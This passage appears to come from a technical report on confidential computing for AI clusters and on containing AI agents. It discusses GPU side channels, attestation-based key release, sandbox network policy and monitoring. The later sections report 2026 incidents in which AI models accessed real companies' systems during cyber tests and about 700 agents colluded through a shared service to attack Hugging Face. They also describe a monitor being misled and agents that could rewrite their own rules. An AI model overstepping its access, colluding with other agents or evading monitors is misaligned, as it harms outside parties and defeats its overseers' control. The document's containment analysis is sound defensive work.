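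Splitting a single GPU doesn't fully isolate the workloads sharing it either. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, presents a side channel in Multi-Instance GPU's partitioned cache. Our company avoids both leaks because its pods always take all eight GPUs in a machine.

### Does every tenant need its own machine?

Kaiser (2026), in *If it’s shared, it’s vulnerable*, a talk by the NVIDIA engineer whose work on Kata came up earlier, draws a radical conclusion from such attacks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

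1. A tenant's attestation covers what runs inside its confidential VM, but not the caches, connections and control plane beneath it.
2. Tenants who share these can attack each other through them. Kaiser counts 39 named attacks and vulnerabilities since 2023.
3. Many of these attacks need the attacker and the victim to be on the same machine, and the scheduler decides who shares a machine. A shared scheduler can therefore deliver the attacker to the victim.
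4. Tenants who distrust each other need separate machines, which removes the shared hardware, and separate control planes, which removes the shared scheduler and database.

Physical access is the one risk that Kaiser says remains, and the talk assigns it to the provider.

The third step is important because placement, which operators usually treat as a question of efficiency, also determines which side channels an attacker can use. The count in the second step is much weaker support than it appears, mainly because the attacks need very different kinds of access. The slides are also inconsistent, since one set of subtotals adds up to 39 and another to 37.

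| Attack in Kaiser's count | Access the attacker needs | Would a dedicated machine stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| NVBleed | A job on the same NVLink network | Yes |
| Three Linux kernel flaws | A container on the same machine | Yes, but so would a VM for each pod |
| TDXRay, BreakFAST and BadAML | The hypervisor | No |
| Fabricked | The hypervisor and the startup firmware | No |
| TEE.fail | The server itself and its operating system | No |
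| ModelSpy | Equipment close enough to pick up electromagnetic signals | No |

Other entries have little to do with AI clusters. FROST identifies applications from a browser tab, and PMPlease concerns RISC-V processors.

Kaiser's main example does not fit the argument. The slides describe TDXRay as an attack by another tenant on the same processor, but Hornetz and colleagues assume a malicious host that controls the hypervisor. Another tenant might also learn something from the shared cache, but TDXRay does not demonstrate this.

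Kaiser also points out that chips such as Apple's Secure Enclave and Google's Titan M2, which share nothing with other software, had no published attacks in the same period. But these small chips do a few fixed jobs with their maker's own code, so their record is weak evidence about the security of a server that has to run a customer's model.

A better argument for dedicated machines is that a malicious tenant would have no other tenants on the host to attack. On a shared machine, a tenant who takes over the host, as in the PwnEscape demonstration, could then try TDXRay or BreakFAST on everyone else there.

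The cost of giving each customer its own machine depends on the size of the jobs. Suppose eight customers need two GPUs each. If they share, they fit on two eight-GPU machines. If they don't, they occupy eight machines and leave three quarters of the GPUs idle. Kaiser's employer, NVIDIA, sells those GPUs, so it would not suffer from the rule. Our company already fills its machines, so it should insist on exclusive use, which costs it almost nothing. A customer with one small model and no dangerous secrets can reasonably accept a confidential VM on a shared machine.

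A separate control plane is cheaper because it needs no GPUs, and it keeps one leaked administrator credential from exposing every customer's cluster. If the rental firm still runs it, though, it protects the company from other tenants but not from the firm. Kaiser's claim that with one tenant "you trust only yourself" is true only if the tenant also owns the building.

### Turning the remedies into rules

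A remedy helps only when some component refuses a job or a key because of it.

| Remedy | Rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware minimum | The broker refuses evidence from older firmware | TEE.fail, TDXRay and the attack on Milan |
| List of approved chips | The broker releases keys only to processors on the list | An attacker with access to a listed machine |
| Proof of location | The broker requires a signed statement of who holds the machine | A dishonest operator |
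| Revocation | The verifier rejects withdrawn keys, and a controller taints the node | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| One tenant per node | The scheduler reserves the node with a label and a taint | The operator |
| Safer tokenizer | The company approves only VM or container images that include it | Other side channels |

A list of approved processors is the most useful addition against TEE.fail. A key that an attacker extracts at home belongs to the attacker's own processor, which is not on the list. The broker has to take the processor's identity from the manufacturer's certificate, because a forger can write anything into the attestation quote. The list should also include the company's spare machines.

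The list is reliable only if the right machines were enrolled. If someone gives the company the identifier of a machine in their garage, the broker will trust that machine from then on. To prevent this, an employee could visit the data centre and record the identifiers in person, which is practical for two machines and a few spares but not for thousands.

**Proof of location.** Larger customers need someone to vouch for where the hardware is. Ordinary TDX evidence is the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a private house. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular platform, and the broker can match that statement to the TDX quote.

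According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had published the mechanism but not the tools when the paper appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft Azure already signed evidence that a VM was running in its cloud. Google did not do so for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs, and neither did smaller hosts such as OVH. Amazon signs Nitro's evidence, but Nitro has no memory encryption to keep Amazon from reading the data.

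An industry alliance called Proof of Cloud instead uses human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls specific machines. Only this first level of verification was in operation. The planned second level uses the method from the research paper mentioned earlier, also called *Proof of Cloud*. That method links the processor's evidence to a TPM so that a malicious hypervisor cannot misstate where a VM runs.

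All these proofs replace trust in an unknown owner with trust in a known one. They stop a stranger with a forged quote, but the rental firm's own staff can still attach a recording device to machine A, and the firm's statement that it controls A would still be true. A government could also compel an operator to cooperate in secret. In 2023, according to the essay, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

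**Revocation.** Once somebody discovers that a key was stolen, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate and the company can remove the processor from its list. But evidence produced with a stolen key looks normal, so checking it won't reveal the theft. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity, and endorsements of the old one stop working. On AMD's Milan processors, the stolen seed is fixed in the chip's fuses, so the only safe response is to stop using the chip for confidential work.

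The rental firm can enforce **one tenant per node** with a taint that only the company's pods tolerate. Under Slurm, a partition or exclusive node allocation does the same. But the company cannot verify this from its own evidence. It can confirm from inside its VM that it has all eight GPUs, but a TDX quote does not list the other VMs on the host, and a small VM without a GPU could share the processor's cache. The contract therefore has to require exclusive use.

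The broker can enforce most of the other rules at key release. In simplified form, with made-up values, the company's policy might be:

```text
release the key only if
  processor in {A, B, spare}
  and firmware version >= 12
  and initdata hash = 7c41...
  and location statement is signed by the rental firm
  and no certificate in the chain is revoked
```

A thief with a forged quote from another server fails the first condition, even if its measurements are convincing. An employee of the rental firm who extracts the key from machine A can satisfy all five conditions. If the company cannot accept that risk, it has to run the model on hardware in its own building.

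## Does a verified environment contain an AI that misbehaves?

If the company ran the model in its own building, it would be protected from the rental firm's staff, but not from the model's behaviour. Suppose the company turns its fine-tuned model into an agent, which uses tools to run commands, edit files and call other services on its own. Before release, the company tests how well the agent can break into computer systems. Even though the hardware is genuine, the administrators are honest and every measurement is correct, the workload itself is now a source of danger.

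A TEE mainly protects the guest from the host. Containment protects the host, its other users and the outside world from the guest.

| | Protection | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The host and its administrators | The workload |
| What has to stay inside | Weights, prompts and other data | The effects of the workload's actions |
| Where to enforce the boundary | In the processor and the VM's approved software | In the hypervisor, the host and the network |
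| What a verifier needs to know | Which software the VM started | What the workload can reach |

A confidential VM still runs under a hypervisor, so it contains a workload about as well as an ordinary VM does. Encrypting its memory does not improve containment.

### The 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

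METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a different failure at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through an internal service they had permission to use, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

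For months, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built its tests knew that the tests had an open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They learned of it during a review in July. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

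### What attestation would have changed

Requiring each test environment to prove its isolation profile before the model could start might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, depending on where the mistake was. If Anthropic had approved a profile without internet access and the partner had deployed something else, a measurement that covered the network settings would have exposed the difference.

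But Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. If the partner had measured the environment without noticing the mistake and supplied the resulting hash as the reference value, every check would have passed, because that hash would have covered the open connection. The process might still have helped, since both sides would have had to agree on written network rules, and someone at Anthropic might have noticed the mistake.

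Attestation would have helped even less at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet access but could reach shared services that offered indirect paths out. An accurate isolation profile would have listed those services as permitted. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and attestation does not detect bugs in approved code.

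| Fault | Would attestation reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The network setting differs from the approved one | Yes, if the measurement covers it | A live test |
| The approved setting is wrong | No | A review of the rules and a live test |
| The setting is right but nothing enforces it | No | A live test |
| The agent misuses a permitted connection | No | Fewer connections and better monitoring |
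| The agent exploits an unknown flaw | No | A separate layer of isolation |

A permitted service can undermine isolation by passing requests on to places the agent cannot reach itself, or by storing data that other agents can read. The company should therefore review what each service can reach and who else uses it. If the agent needs software packages, the company can load a read-only copy into each sandbox in advance, so the agent does not need to connect to a shared service to get them.

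### What encrypted memory hides

Monitoring has to catch misbehaviour that the network rules permit, but a confidential VM makes some monitoring impossible. Red Hat presents this as an advantage of confidential containers, because the platform's operator can keep them running without being able to inspect them. Developers of powerful models want more inspection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes expanded monitoring of host machines, meant to show unexpected behaviour as it happens. OpenAI is adding sensors to its hosts to detect, among other things, workloads that gain extra privileges. On the host of a confidential VM, such a sensor could measure how much data the VM sends and how busy it is, but could not detect which programs it runs.

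The company can largely avoid this conflict by running the model and the agent's commands on separate VMs, since the commands usually don't need the encrypted memory that the weights do. The model server can stay in its confidential VM, while the agent's commands run in an ordinary VM that holds no weights and that the host can monitor. The agent sends requests to the model over the network.

If the agent also handles a customer's confidential data, its sandbox needs encrypted memory. The monitoring program then has to be part of the approved VM image. An agent that took over the VM's kernel could turn the program off, so the company should also monitor the VM's traffic from outside.

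Whoever runs the model server can also monitor the agent's written reasoning and the commands it requests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the company's most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore get its facts about the network from a source other than the agent.

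### Network rules that a verifier can check

A verifier can confirm that an agent's network access is limited only if the measurement includes the rules for outgoing connections. In Yang and colleagues' dstack-capsule, the evidence already covers each pod's list of permitted destinations, which a network controller turns into firewall rules. The program that produces the evidence also signs a statement containing a hash of the pod's network policy, and the key service checks this signature before releasing the pod's keys.

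This design suits containment better than most confidential computing because Yang and colleagues treat the pod's developer as a possible attacker who may be working with the cloud operator. However, they report no test in which a pod tried to reach a forbidden destination. The firewall rules also depend on the kernel that the pods share, so an agent that took over this kernel could remove the rules without changing the node's measurements.

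The company therefore needs another barrier outside the agent's VM. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The rental firm is not under suspicion in this scenario, so its hosts and network equipment can enforce the outer layer.

On Kubernetes, a network policy for the agent's namespace could look like this:

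```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agent-tests
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: model-gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

It lets the agent's pods connect only to a gateway that forwards requests to the model. It also blocks name lookups, so the pods need the gateway's IP address.

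The hash of a network policy file doesn't by itself show that the cluster enforces the policy. Kubernetes stores network policies but leaves enforcement to the cluster's networking software, some of which ignores them. On a cluster with such software, the API server would accept the policy and its hash would match the reference value, but the agent could still reach the whole internet.

### Testing the boundary before the agent starts

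A live test can find this fault because it checks what the sandbox can reach, whatever its configuration. The company could make the test a condition for access to the model:

1. The company starts the sandbox without the agent.
2. A test program connects to the model gateway, which should succeed.
3. The program tries to reach a server the company runs on the internet, a few internal services and another sandbox. All of these attempts should fail.
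4. If every result is as expected, the key broker gives the gateway the credential it needs to use the model, and the agent starts.

The successful connection in step 2 matters because a sandbox with a broken network card would also pass step 3. The company's internet server should also record whether a connection arrived, so the result does not depend only on the sandbox's report.

The broker can contain this agent by withholding the credential for its model, because the agent cannot do anything without the model. The credential should stay in the gateway, where the agent cannot copy it. Anthropic likewise wants evaluators to keep such keys outside the test environment and to block all outside connections except to the model.

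A test like this covers only the paths it tries. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a series of tests. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test isolation regularly, because unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

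A live test also keeps the prompt accurate. Anthropic thinks telling its models they had no internet access may have led them to question whether the systems they found were real. It now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

### Who may change the rules

An agent that can edit its own network rules is not contained, so OpenAI's new controls are designed to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Kubernetes combines the connections that each network policy allows, so anyone who can create a policy in the agent's namespace can allow a new connection without changing the original policy. The agent's account must therefore not have permission to create policies there.

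Changes to the reference values should need the same two-person approval as changes to the broker's release rule, using credentials that no agent can access. If the company also uses agents to maintain its cluster, one of them might otherwise be able to edit the file that stores those values. It could then change both the environment and the expected hash, and the verifier would approve the result.

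Rules that change during a run cause a further problem. NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software for running agents under restrictions. It fixes a sandbox's file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but NVIDIA says that operators can reload the network rules at any time. An agent blocked by a restriction can propose a change, and a person gives the final approval.

This is convenient, but if the agent starts at 9:00 with one permitted destination and an employee approves another at 11:00, the evidence from 9:00 no longer describes what the agent can reach. The company should either forbid changes during a test or pause the agent after each change until the broker has approved the new rules and the live test has passed again.

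### Do current agent tools attest their isolation?

Several tools run agents on Kubernetes, but attestation is not among the features that the specialised ones advertise.

| Tool | Main isolation | Attestation of the isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox | gVisor or another chosen runtime | None of its own, so it depends on the runtime |
| Red Hat build of Agent Sandbox | A Kata VM | Described only for Red Hat's separate confidential containers |
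| Agent Substrate | gVisor or a small VM | Not in its list of features |
| OpenShell | Linux kernel controls and an outside supervisor | Not in its list of features |
| dstack-capsule | Containers in a shared confidential VM | Yes, including the network rules |

dstack-capsule is a general system for confidential pods and was not built specifically for agents.

CNCF's *Why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026) describes Agent Sandbox as a Kubernetes project that gives agents an identity, persistent storage and a managed life cycle. Agent Sandbox isolates agents through the ordinary runtime setting in the pod's specification, as Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* shows with gVisor. An operator could probably set this to a confidential runtime and get attestation evidence from the VM that runs the pod. That evidence would identify the VM's software but would not cover network rules that the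 cluster enforces outside the VM.

Red Hat's version, still a preview in August 2026, uses Kata VMs and keeps some ready in advance so that agents start quickly.

#### Agents that move between workers

Agent Substrate, a Google-led project, is designed to run many agents cheaply. Most agents are idle most of the time, so it suspends idle ones and resumes each on any free worker pod when a request arrives. In a demonstration, it ran about 250 agents on eight pods. The project is in early development and not ready for production use.

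This arrangement would be hard to attest. When an agent resumes, Agent Substrate restores its memory and files from a saved copy, which a measurement of the worker at startup does not cover. A verifier would also need a hash of the saved copy, taken when the agent was suspended and checked when it resumes. A matching hash would show only that nobody had altered the copy in storage. If the agent had taken over its own software before the suspension, resuming it would also restore the altered software.

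The live test would also have to cover every worker that might receive the agent, because two workers can have different network connections.

#### Checking what a policy permits

OpenShell addresses two faults that attestation misses. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outgoing request and holds the real credentials. NVIDIA says that, for some types of traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. This could stop agents from leaving messages for each other in a shared service, but not if the service records their read requests where other agents can see them.

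OpenShell's policy prover can catch an approved setting that is wrong. It uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits and, if they don't, gives an example of a forbidden action that the policy allows. If Anthropic's partner had described its network in such a policy, and Anthropic had set "no internet access" as the limit, the prover could have found the conflict before any test began. But the prover checks only the permissions in its model, so it would miss an indirect path through a service whose connections nobody had described, or a firewall that did not enforce the policy.

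The prover and attestation would work well together, because the prover checks what a policy permits and attestation can show that the approved policy was loaded. The live test then checks whether the network enforces that policy. In November 2026, NVIDIA contributed OpenShell to CNCF, which had also accepted Agent Substrate. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Google are working on connecting OpenShell and Agent Substrate.

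For its own tests, the company should run the agent's commands in a Kata VM without encrypted memory and keep OpenShell's supervisor outside that VM. The VM should be able to connect only to the model gateway. The company should also be able to stop the agent from outside by withdrawing the gateway's credential and shutting down the VM. Withdrawing the credential alone would cut off the model, but any program the agent had already started would keep running.
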